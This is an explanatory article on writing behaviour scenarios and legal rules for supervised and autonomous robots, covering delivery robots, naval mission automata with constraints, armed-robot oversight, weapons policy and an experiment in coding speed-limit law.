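# Specifying behaviour scenarios and legal rules for robots under mission supervision or full autonomy

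## What it means to write a robot's permitted behaviour in advance

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person steering it. Examples include driverless taxis, crewless boats and some care robots. Because nobody is at the controls when the robot meets a closed road or a child on a scooter, people have to decide beforehand how it should behave. They do this with scenarios and behaviour rules. A scenario describes a situation and how it unfolds, such as a van blocking the pavement just as a cyclist comes up behind. A behaviour rule states what the robot must, may or must not do under given conditions. Engineers invent some of these rules, and others come from law, most of which legislators wrote for human drivers or sailors.

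### Who decides, and when

A delivery robot, a knee-high box on six wheels, might carry a parcel from a shop to a house 800 metres away, along pavements and across one road. A company can run the robot in three ways.

Under remote control, a person watches the camera picture and steers. That person judges the gap in the traffic and reacts to the dog. The robot needs hardly any rules of its own, but it does need some. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, counts someone who guides a machine by remote control as its driver. It requires the machine to stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a stop signal arrives, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. (Cars, seagoing ships, aircraft and weapons fall outside this law,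 and The Art of Service's *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)* gives 20 January 2027 as the date from which it applies.)

Under mission supervision, a person sets the mission and its limits (this address, these streets, before nine in the evening) and can intervene, but does not steer. The robot's software chooses the path, the speed and when to cross. The Machinery Regulation describes a narrower role for a "supervisor", who receives information and alerts from a distance and can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine's own control system must still perform the safety functions, and the machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

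Under full autonomy, the robot makes the delivery and nobody stands ready to intervene while it does so. A person still chose the task.

| Decision | Remote control | Mission supervision | Full autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where to deliver | Person | Person, beforehand | Person, beforehand |
| When to cross the road | Person, at the kerb | Software, at the kerb | Software, at the kerb |
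| How to pass a van on the pavement | Person steers round it | Software tries what the rules allow, then alerts the supervisor | Software tries what the rules allow, then waits or turns back |
| What to do if the radio link fails | Robot stops | Robot follows a written fallback | Trip goes on |

How much behaviour must be written in advance depends on how the robot is controlled. If a van blocks a delivery robot's path, a remote driver can see that the road is empty and decide in a couple of seconds to go round, without any written rule. A supervised robot may need only one rule, to stop and alert its supervisor if the free width is under 90 centimetres. For a robot without a supervisor, somebody has to write down how long it waits, whether it may use the carriageway, for how many metres and in what traffic, and what happens to the parcel if it may not.

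Cost is one reason to remove the human operator, and the physical limits of remote control are another. In *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, Edwards notes that command links can drop out or be jammed by an enemy, and that remotely operated aircraft have delays of one to five seconds. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the delivery robot would travel between 1.4 and 7 metres before it reacted to a command with the same delay. Where decisions have to be very fast, Edwards expects people to exercise oversight by setting the system's parameters, which means writing rules. Naval robots that carry their mission constraints with them are a clear example.

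Edwards objects that "autonomous" literally describes an entity that sets its own rules, so no machine with an assigned mission qualifies. Most people use the word more loosely and divide autonomy into levels. SAE International, the automotive engineers' society, defines six levels for road vehicles, and the International Maritime Organization defines four for ships. roboticlab.eu's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* treats such levels as an "expectation function", a statement of whether the human or the machine senses, decides and acts, which is the useful part of any scale. *Automated Vehicles*, the summary of a 2018 law reform consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, explains that the important step on the SAE scale is from level 3, where a human must respond when the system asks for help, to level 4, where the vehicle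 must reach safety by itself.

### The parts of a behaviour rule

*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) builds a rule from a condition, an action, and a mode that makes the action a duty or a prohibition. In its example, three robots serve six offices, and the rule forbids a robot to move into an office that another robot occupies. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) adds relations such as "before" and "inside", so that a rule can require the customer to pay before the waiter serves the food.

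A robot on the street needs more than this. Here is a crossing rule for the delivery robot:

- Condition: the robot is at the kerb of a signalled crossing and the pedestrian light is green.
- Permission: it may start to cross.
- Exception: it must wait if an emergency vehicle is approaching.
- Time limit: once it starts, it must reach the far kerb within 15 seconds.
- Fallback: if it cannot, it must go to the nearest kerb it can reach, stop there and send an alert.

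A rule written for a robot needs to include its exceptions, because leaving one out can change what the robot does in an emergency. British law makes it an offence to drive on the pavement, but the Road Traffic Act 1988 exempts a driver who does so to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission point out that a similar offence in England and Wales, dating from 1835, has no such exemption. A car programmed with only the 1835 offence would never swerve onto the pavement, even to avoid a child. Much of the law consists of defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides them.

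Time limits need a notation that can express order and duration, such as the temporal logic researchers have used to write German motorway rules. Fallbacks are hard to specify because stopping is not always safe. A car's fallback is called a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the vehicle enters when it cannot safely go on. The two Commissions give a stop in the current lane as one example and a manoeuvre out of the traffic as another, and in 2018 they found no standard for what should qualify. The delivery robot has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since stopping halfway across the road is about the worst thing it can do.

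### When no rule applies

Whoever writes a rule set must also decide what a robot may do when no rule applies. Criado and Such let a robot do anything by default, with duties and prohibitions as the exceptions. The opposite default forbids whatever nobody has expressly permitted. The Machinery Regulation applies this default to a machine's supervisor, who may only order it to stop, start or move to safety. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a similarly restrictive default for weapons, under which a human would choose every target. Looser control would be lawful only under internationally agreed "if-then" exceptions, which would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They would never allow a weapon to select and attack targets with no human involved after activation.

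Suppose the delivery robot reaches a flooded underpass and its rules don't cover water. Under default permission, it drives in. Under default prohibition, it stops, which is better, but it will also stop at every heap of autumn leaves until someone adds leaves to the list of things it may drive through. On a quiet pavement, the result is a late parcel.

Driverless vehicles combine the two defaults. The manufacturer sets an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. These may limit the type of road, the city, the speed (for example, under 12 kilometres per hour) or the weather (for example, no snow). The system must not drive outside this domain, but within it the vehicle may do anything the traffic rules do not forbid.

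### Why nobody can list every scenario

A robot's permitted behaviour needs to be written as rules because there are too many situations to list each one with the right behaviour beside it. Suppose the delivery robot tracks ten yes-or-no conditions: dark, raining, pavement blocked, child nearby, dog nearby, crossing light working, radio link up, battery low, emergency vehicle near, parcel on board. Each condition doubles the count, so ten of them give 2^10 = 1,024 situations. At five minutes each, a reviewer could cover them in about 85 hours, which is feasible. But a scenario unfolds over time, and two successive moments give 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about ten years of continuous work at the same rate. Some of these combinations cannot occur, but distance and speed have far more than two values.

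Rules avoid this problem because one rule covers many situations. A rule that applies whenever two particular conditions out of the ten are true covers 256 of the 1,024 situations. But if a second rule depends in the same way on two other conditions, both rules apply in 64 situations, and quite possibly nobody has examined any of them.

Someone also had to choose the ten conditions. In the full paper behind the 2018 summary, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart cite a study of situations that call for "common sense driving", by the transport research agency Transport Systems Catapult. Its examples include overtaking an unsteady cyclist on a hill and responding to children near the carriageway. The study found that such edge cases arise routinely.

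### Words with unsettled edges

Even a situation that a rule's drafters foresaw may not fit its words. In a classic example from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction cannot settle those cases, because "logic is silent on how to classify particulars", so someone has to decide them. Legal terms are said to have an open texture because they have clear cases but no settled answer for some unforeseen ones. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term for language in general, and Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, asks whether law has an open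 texture beyond that of the language its rules use.

Hart mentions three features that one might take from the standard case of a vehicle: it is normally used on land, can carry a person, and can propel itself. The delivery robot has the first and last features but does not carry people. It may therefore enter the park if the programmer's definition of a vehicle requires all three features, but not if the definition leaves out carrying people. Hart offered the list as an example of bad judging, because it picks features arbitrarily and ignores social aims. But a programmer can hardly avoid using something like it, because the code needs some test for what counts as a vehicle.

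Existing statutes also have gaps. In England and Wales, the offence of taking a "conveyance" without authority covers only things built to carry a person. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart considered the case of a group lifting a pizza delivery vehicle onto a bus shelter, and concluded that this would not appear to be a crime. The equivalent offence in Scotland covers any motor vehicle.

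Lon Fuller, who answered Hart in the same year, doubted that a rule's wording settles even the core cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's counterexample, a military truck in perfect working order that patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that one cannot tell whether the rule covers it without knowing the rule's purpose. For robots this is the more awkward objection, because a programmer can encode a rule's wording and lose its purpose entirely. Hart, however, thought that the legal realists, who concentrated on difficult appeal cases, overstated how uncertain law is day to day. Most cases a robot meets will also be clear. But it makes a great many trips, and when it meets an unclear case, no judge will be there to decide it.

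Some laws set a precise rule, such as a speed limit. Others set a deliberately imprecise standard, such as "reasonable care" or the "due care and attention" that British law requires of drivers. A human driver judges on the spot what the standard requires, and a court may review that judgement later. For a robot, an engineer has to make the judgement in advance and express it in numbers, such as one metre of clearance and 4 kilometres per hour near children.

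Precise rules are easier to encode, but not as easy as they look. Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers from overtaking the vehicle nearest a pedestrian crossing if it has stopped to give way to pedestrians. The two Commissions consider a bus that has broken down on the crossing and conclude that the rule does not necessarily forbid passing it. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* examines similar obstacles in Dutch traffic law, including exceptions, conflicts between rules, and vagueness.

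### Four questions about a rule set

Whether a robot "follows the rules" is four separate questions, and a robot can do well on three of them and still hurt someone.

1. Is the rule set consistent? Suppose the delivery robot must never stop on the carriageway and must stop at once if the radio link fails. Both rules are sensible. If the link fails halfway across the road, no action satisfies both.
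2. Does it match the law? This can depend on what one means by the law. Police guidelines in Britain indicate a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 miles per hour, which makes 35 in a 30 zone. A car that never exceeds 30 matches the statute, and one that sometimes does 33 matches police practice.
3. Does the software obey it? A good rule about stopping two metres from a pedestrian is worth little if the programmer confused metres with feet.
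4. Does the robot perceive the facts that the rule depends on?

The last of these concerns grounding, which means deciding from sensor data whether a condition in a rule is true. Tomic and colleagues describe it as a link between abstract terms and concrete things, as when children playing football in a meadow use two trees as goalposts. When sensor data is missing, violations can go undetected. In an example from Criado and Such, cameras cover only some of the corridors, so when two robots enter an occupied office through corridors without cameras, the monitoring software detects no violation. Criado and Such then have the software reason backwards, inferring that a robot leaving an office must have entered it earlier, and it detects noticeably more violations. An experiment with a robot arm has since measured grounding errors directly.

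People check rule sets in four main ways. In a review, lawyers and engineers read the rules against the statute, which is the only way to find out whether the two match. Simulation runs the software through invented scenarios. Bhuiyan's *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a test of Queensland's overtaking rules on simulated manoeuvres, with domain experts interpreting the results. Formal verification proves that a model of the system satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows, so it can settle whether the rules are consistent but cannot account for anything the model leaves out, such as a puddle. A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether the robot is breaking a rule or about to break one. If it relies on the robot's own cameras, it will miss whatever they miss.

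## Naval robots given missions with constraints

Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a crewless submarine spends most of a mission out of contact with its supervisor. Its orders must therefore include, before launch, anything the supervisor wants it to do or avoid. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, which educates US naval officers, has worked on such orders since the early 1990s. The group wants orders that an officer can read and approve and that a robot can execute.

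Navies have long sent out ships they could not contact, so captains sailed with written orders and rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when to use force. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) argue that robots can work under the same loose supervision, and that this takes careful orders rather than an artificial conscience.

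### A mission as a graph of goals

The robot's software has three layers, which the group compares to a submarine's crew. The bottom layer moves the rudder and sets the engine speed, as sailors do. The middle layer, like the watch officers, combines those actions into behaviours such as holding a depth, avoiding obstacles or searching an area. The top layer, like the captain, chooses the next goal. It starts a goal, waits for the result, then looks up the next goal and starts it, without navigating or tracking time itself.

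Three results are possible: the robot achieves the goal, fails to achieve it, or is about to break a constraint. A constraint is a condition that must hold while the robot pursues a goal, such as staying 1,000 metres from other vessels. Early versions had only success and failure. An imminent violation is now separate from failure because a commander may want a different response to each. For example, the robot should perhaps search the next area if it finds nothing in the first, but leave if a merchant ship is approaching.

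The group's standard example is a search-and-sample mission with five goals.

| Goal | Next, after success | Next, after failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
| 2. Take an environmental sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet vehicle 2 in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

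From launch to recovery, the vehicle's position estimate must be accurate enough, its safety equipment must work, and it must be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres. During goals 1 to 3, its mission systems must also work. During goals 1 to 4, it must stay either at least 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep, so it may pass under a lane at 25 metres but not at 15. It must also stay at least 1,000 metres from any surface vessel it detects. These conditions are unusually clear-cut, since the civilian collision rules at sea rarely give a distance.

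In one of the group's simulated runs, the search of Area A succeeds but the sampling fails. The software skips to goal 5, the vehicle reaches the recovery position, and the mission counts as complete, even though the vehicle has no sample, Area B is unsearched, and vehicle 2 is still waiting in Area C. The commander may want this outcome, but it would be better to notice it before launch.

In another run, an impending constraint violation ends the search of Area A and sends the vehicle to goal 4, the rendezvous. Further violations end the rendezvous and then goal 5, the return to base, so the mission aborts. A single fault could cause all three violations, because the navigation constraint applies to every goal. A vehicle that lost track of its position in Area A would fail goals 4 and 5 in turn and abort without going anywhere. Someone still has to decide what a submarine should do when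 its mission aborts, for instance whether it should surface.

### The automaton in symbols

The group calls this arrangement a Mission Execution Automaton and defines it as M = (Q, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, b, δ, γ, q₀, F).

- Q is the finite set of states. In the example these are the five goals and the two endings, "complete" and "aborted".
- q₀ is the starting state, goal 1. F is the set of final states, the two endings.
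- Γᵢ is the set of calls that the top layer can make to the middle layer, such as "search Area A". One member of it, b, is a blank that calls nothing. No response then arrives, so the automaton stays where it is.
- Γᵣ is the set of responses: success, failure and constraint.
- γ: Q → Γᵢ assigns a call to each state, so γ(goal 1) = "search Area A".
- δ: (Q \ F) × Γᵣ → Q is the transition function. It takes a state that is not final and a response, and gives the next state. For example, δ(goal 1, success) = goal 2 and δ(goal 1, constraint) = goal 4.

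Constraints form a further set, C, and a function τ assigns to each state the constraints that apply in it. For example, τ(goal 5) includes the navigation constraint but not the shipping-lane constraint, which no longer applies on the way home.

This design resembles a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with an outside agent in place of the tape. The agent can be a robot, a simulator or a person at a keyboard. The top layer gets the same three responses from any of them, so an officer can stand in for the submarine by typing in the results. In the programming language Prolog, the engine that runs missions takes 14 lines and the orders for this mission take 28.

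### Rehearsing every possible run

If each goal can only succeed or fail, the example has 18 possible runs from start to finish. The third response adds more, but a five-goal graph without loops has at most 3^5 = 243 runs. At a minute each, an officer could play through all 243 in about four hours. Twenty goals would allow up to 3^20 runs, roughly 3.5 billion, so the method depends on keeping the top layer small.

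For bigger graphs, a patient person could check each transition instead of every run. The next goal depends only on the current goal and its result, so twenty goals have just 60 transitions. But they could easily approve "if sampling fails, go home" by itself and forget about vehicle 2, a mistake they would see only by following a whole run.

Rehearsal can cover everything only if the top layer has no loops, dead ends or goals that the vehicle can never reach. The middle layer doesn't have these limits, because a search through unmapped terrain has to move forward, back up and try again. No one can test such a search on every possible seabed, so the group sets a deadline for it. If the search overruns, the middle layer reports failure and the top layer moves on to the goal set for that outcome.

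Before settling on small graphs, the group built a submarine, Phoenix, that deduced its actions from a set of facts and rules, so nobody had to write out the branches. This worked in the water, but it had a serious drawback. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) write in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* that experience with Phoenix convinced them that nobody can, in general, prove such a system correct for a given mission. If two of the rules contradict each other, the system's behaviour becomes unpredictable.

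Trying every run is the crudest kind of formal verification. It checks the order of the goals but not whether the sonar can detect a small wooden fishing boat, because during a rehearsal the officer types "success".

### Checking orders against the vehicle

A second check is for orders that make no sense or that the vehicle could not follow. The group wrote a Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, with rules on how they may relate. A mission must start with exactly one goal, and each goal can have at most one successor for each result. A vehicle can perform a mission only if it has the capability for every goal and can identify every constraint.

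A vehicle whose sonar reaches 3,000 metres does not qualify for the search-and-sample mission, because it cannot measure whether it is meeting the 5,000-metre detection constraint. If a planner assigns it the mission, an automated reasoner can report the mismatch before launch. A rehearsal would miss the mismatch because a person at a keyboard stands in for the vehicle, so the sonar's range is not tested.

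The guiding precept of the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* is that validated orders give commanders confidence that a robot will do what they tell it to do and nothing they forbid. The ontology supports only part of this. A person has to enter what the sonar can detect, and the reasoner treats the entry as true. More seriously, the ontology's rules allow a mission to have no constraints. Orders that omit the shipping-lane constraint would therefore still pass validation, and only a human reviewer would notice the omission. The web standard behind the ontology also handles statements about "every constraint" awkwardly, and a separate program has to enforce the ban on loops.

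### Four scenarios, from rescue to deception

The 2020 report applies the method to four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty. The weapons maker Raytheon paid for the work, and one of the three authors was a Raytheon engineer.

| Scenario | What the robot does by itself | What a person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sailor overboard | Launches, finds the sailor, tracks them until they are safe, returns | Orders it to stand off if it gets in the way, or takes manual control |
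| Lifeboat tracking | Finds a drifting lifeboat beyond the horizon, follows it, acts as a beacon and relays messages | Monitors and coordinates the rescue; sets default behaviour in advance in case the link drops |
| Pirate boats | Finds and follows boats attacking a merchant ship, issues warnings | Confirms who is friend or foe, controls the pace of escalation, must order lethal force before the robot uses it |
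| Hospital-ship decoy | Patrols around a naval force, detects threatening signals, compares them with what it knows of the ship | Confirms the identification, must permit lethal force before the robot uses it |

These are the basis for four qualification levels for robots, much like those a sailor earns. The lowest covers lifesaving close to the ship, and the highest covers lethal force against an enemy who uses deception.

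In the decoy scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to transmit a warship's electromagnetic signals. One robot detects the signals and attacks, which is a war crime. A second robot checks the identification first and, lacking permission to use lethal force, holds its fire, raises the alarm and starts looking for the real culprit. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the first robot has practically no identification step and few people would defend such a weapon.

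The problem is harder if the enemy also jams the link. Brutzman and colleagues allow a person to authorise force either in real time or in advance, with the permission stored in the robot's memory. Without stored permission, the robot cannot shoot while the link is jammed, which protects the hospital ship but also any real warship. With stored permission, the attack depends on whether the robot's software classifies the contact as hostile, and the enemy built the decoy to make that classification wrong. The mission diagram can look the same with or without stored permission.

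Holding fire also carries risks. In October 2000, attackers in Yemen brought a small boat full of explosives up to the American destroyer USS Cole, and the paper notes that the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response.

The lifeboat and pirate missions also contain loops, which the earlier design had banned from the top layer. Following a drifting boat, for example, means repeating the same few tasks for hours. Without a maximum number of repeats or a deadline, a graph with a loop has unlimited possible runs, so an officer cannot rehearse them all. The paper lists suitable stopping conditions, such as low power or a time-out, but leaves expressing them precisely in the mission language to future work.

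### What has been to sea

The group's sea trials involved much simpler missions. In the 1990s, Phoenix, about 1.8 metres long, followed a fixed script in Monterey Bay, with no branch for a failed goal. In the 2000s, its successor Aries, about 2.4 metres long, ran missions there that branched on success and failure, and the group checked them by going through all possible outcomes. Neither vehicle's missions included ethical constraints.

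By 2020, the researchers had run an eight-phase version of the sailor-overboard mission in simulation, with a person supplying the results, and had laid out all four scenarios in their simulator. They listed fuller demonstrations and field experiments as next steps. The sea trials therefore support the branching on success and failure, but the third branch, meant to keep the robot within the law, had been tried only in simulation.

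### The law of armed conflict as a coding problem

An armed robot's orders have to respect the law of armed conflict, and two of its principles, distinction and proportionality, are especially hard to encode. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. In their 2013 paper, Brutzman and colleagues describe proportionality as limiting force to what a legitimate objective requires and allowing unintended harm to civilians only if it is reasonable given the objective's importance. They call these concerns vaguely defined and hard to quantify.

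On distinction, they write that one can straightforwardly program a robot never to target civilians, setting aside the general problem of identifying who is who. That leaves out much of the difficulty. "Never attack a civilian vessel" takes one line of code, but the robot can't apply the rule without knowing whether the men in the boat ahead are pirates or fishermen. This is a problem of grounding, and the goal graph has no method for solving it, so it takes the answer as a one-word input.

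Proportionality is worse, because even perfect sensors would not settle it. The group requires every constraint to come out clearly true or false. An officer could try to comply by writing a number, say no attack if the robot expects more than two civilian deaths. If the target is a skiff that is already running away, two deaths are far too many. If it is a boat about to ram a crowded ferry with explosives, a limit of two may be absurdly strict. The right number depends on what is at stake, which may become clear only during the mission. (The law also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, and "feasible" has the same problem.)

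The group keeps such judgements away from the robot. In a doubtful case, the vehicle either aborts the mission and returns home or refers the decision to a commander. The 2013 paper gives the example of an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine preserve where it is illegal to follow. It adds that underwater is a fairly easy place to start, since few civilians are there and charts show most of what is on the seabed.

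This answer is reasonable for submarines but works less well for the later scenarios, which take place largely on the surface, among hostages, merchant crews and a hospital ship. It also assumes that the software can tell when a case is doubtful, although a case involving a good decoy doesn't look doubtful.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took the opposite approach in the late 2000s and proposed putting the legal judgement inside the robot. His "ethical governor" sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It allows an attack only if no encoded prohibition from the law of war or the rules of engagement applies and the robot has a positive obligation to attack. A further step estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or an aiming point that would reduce it. Another component imitates guilt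 by making the robot less ready to use force after an attack does more damage than predicted.

Brutzman and colleagues dismiss this line of research as dependent on models of moral reasoning that nobody has built. The criticism applies more to Arkin's artificial guilt than to his governor, which is a rule check similar to their own constraints. The main disagreement is about proportionality, because Arkin would have software estimate whether the civilian harm is acceptable, while the Monterey design leaves that decision to a person. Someone would still have to tell Arkin's software how much harm a given objective justifies.

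Arkin argues that soldiers also break the law, out of fear, anger or exhaustion, and that it would be wrong not to use a machine that made lethal decisions more reliably. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that one cannot hold a robot accountable for what it does, and concludes that using lethal robots is unethical in itself. According to the 2013 paper, other critics add that the commander, the operator and the manufacturer could all escape blame because the machine made the decision. They also point out that robots make it feasible to launch some attacks that nobody would otherwise have launched, so a more precise weapon can still lead to more civilian deaths.

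The Monterey group has a decent reply to the point about accountability, which is that an officer who has rehearsed every run and approved the orders can answer for them. But rehearsal only lets the officer foresee the order of the goals. If the robot mistakes a fishing boat for a pirate skiff, it will follow a sequence the officer approved, but the officer will not have foreseen the attack. Arkin's governor has the same weakness because it works from the same sensor data.

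### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. By that definition, the robot in the pirate scenario is an autonomous weapon if human permission to attack is already in its memory and its software picks the boat, but not if a person approves each attack as it arises.

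The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that leaves much room for interpretation, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. At the launch of the 2023 version, the responsible Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless an exemption applies. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Monterey method fits comfortably within these rules, but so would designs with much less human control.

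The text may change soon, or may already have changed. The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, which fell on about 3 September. A Senate committee has also put the words about human judgement into its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make them law if the bill passes.

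Military doctrine seems to be moving towards looser supervision. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The Monterey scenarios require a person's permission before a robot uses lethal force, whereas a monitored robot would attack unless a person stopped it, and nobody could do so if communication with the robot were lost.

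### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts submitted a set of "elements for an instrument" to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Campaigners wanted the conference to agree a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol based on these elements (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

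In the early hours of 21 November, the conference agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. The experts are to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

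In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists only five against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. But the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. Russia dragged out the talks and the United States did not support binding rules either, according to a Guardian report cited in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

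The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A navy that had fully rehearsed its robot's goal graph could rightly argue that the sequence of goals is predictable, but the Red Cross is worried about the effects of an attack, which depend on what the robot takes its target to be. A ban on targeting people might also rule out the pirate mission if the robot attacked on stored permission, even if its orders were good.

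## Programmers asked to turn a law into code

The naval researchers in Monterey wrote their own constraints, so they could choose ones with clear distances and depths. A company that puts a robot on a public road has to obey statutes that other people wrote, which its programmers have to turn into software. Two experiments have tested how reliably people do this. The first used a speed limit, one of the simplest laws.

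### Fifty-two programs for one commute

In 2013, Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of the US Military Academy at West Point and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog presented a paper called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* They had taken speed data for an hour-long commute from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius and compiled a second file of realistic speed limits. They gave both files to 52 programmers, third-year computer science students at West Point. Each student, working alone, had two weeks to write a program that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

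The students worked in three groups. According to the paper, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the first group had to implement "the letter of the law". The second also received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy. The third got both the specification and a spoken briefing on it.

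The speeds and the limits were the same for everyone. Yet the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on a University of Oxford blog, reports. If a sensor takes one reading per second, a driver who spends a quarter of an hour slightly over the limit could get 900 tickets from one program and none from another. (A range depends on its two most extreme programs, so it is a poor guide to how far apart two typical students were.)

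Some students, particularly those asked to follow the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The researchers later asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in a back door for herself.

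### Eleven tickets, two or one

A short invented example shows where such differences come from. The limit is 30 miles per hour, and a sensor records the car's speed once a second for 16 seconds:

29, 30, 31, 32, 33, 34, 36, 36, 34, 33, 32, 31, 30, 29, 31, 30

Ten consecutive speed readings are over the limit, as is another near the end. The table shows the number of tickets under three interpretations of the law, first using the recorded speeds and then assuming the sensor reads 2 miles per hour too high.

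| What counts as an offence | Tickets, speeds as recorded | Tickets, sensor 2 mph too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every reading above 30 | 11 | 6 |
| Every unbroken spell above 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Every unbroken spell above 30 that reaches 35 | 1 | 0 |

The third row uses the British police guideline of 10% plus 2 miles per hour over the limit. A programmer who followed American habits and allowed 10 miles per hour over would issue no tickets.

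Both interpretations have awkward consequences. Under the first, a sensor that takes two readings a second instead of one produces about twice as many tickets for the same drive. Under the second, a driver who holds 36 for an hour commits one offence, while a driver whose speed wobbles around 30 commits dozens. A programmer could fix this by ending a spell only after a full minute at or below the limit, but would have to invent that one-minute threshold.

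Sensor error raises a different problem, because a court may have to decide whether to trust the sensor's reading. Breathalysers also test people against a numerical limit, and Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* reports that American courts have found serious flaws in the devices and their software. Defendants have still struggled to get the source code.

A driver can break the speed limit even while trying to obey it. In the experiment, the Prius went over the limit on hills with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. A driverless car that must never exceed 30 therefore has to aim for a lower speed, perhaps 28, and an engineer has to choose the margin.

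### Discretion before and after the fact

Part of the disagreement among the 52 programs was about whether the law should punish every violation. Police officers usually let small ones go. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that legislators wrote many laws assuming patchy, lenient enforcement, so perfect enforcement would change what those laws do.

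Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. If a government automates one of these, they want it to preserve human judgement and some inefficiency in the others. For example, a camera may detect a violation, but a person should decide whether it deserves a ticket. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Hartzog and colleagues concede that automation can also reduce bias. This concession is substantial, because an officer who can let some drivers off can choose them by their looks.

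At the 2013 conference, Hartzog called perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement. A robot that cannot break a rule is a case of perfect prevention, but part of the objection does not apply to it. The 2015 article defends people's freedom to disobey unjust laws, citing Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and a delivery robot has no conscience to follow. The remaining problem is that a programmer has to foresee the excuses for breaking a rule, whereas a police officer can excuse a driver after hearing what happened. Police who send notices to robotaxi firms can still be lenient afterwards, but that doesn't help the car decide what to do on the road.

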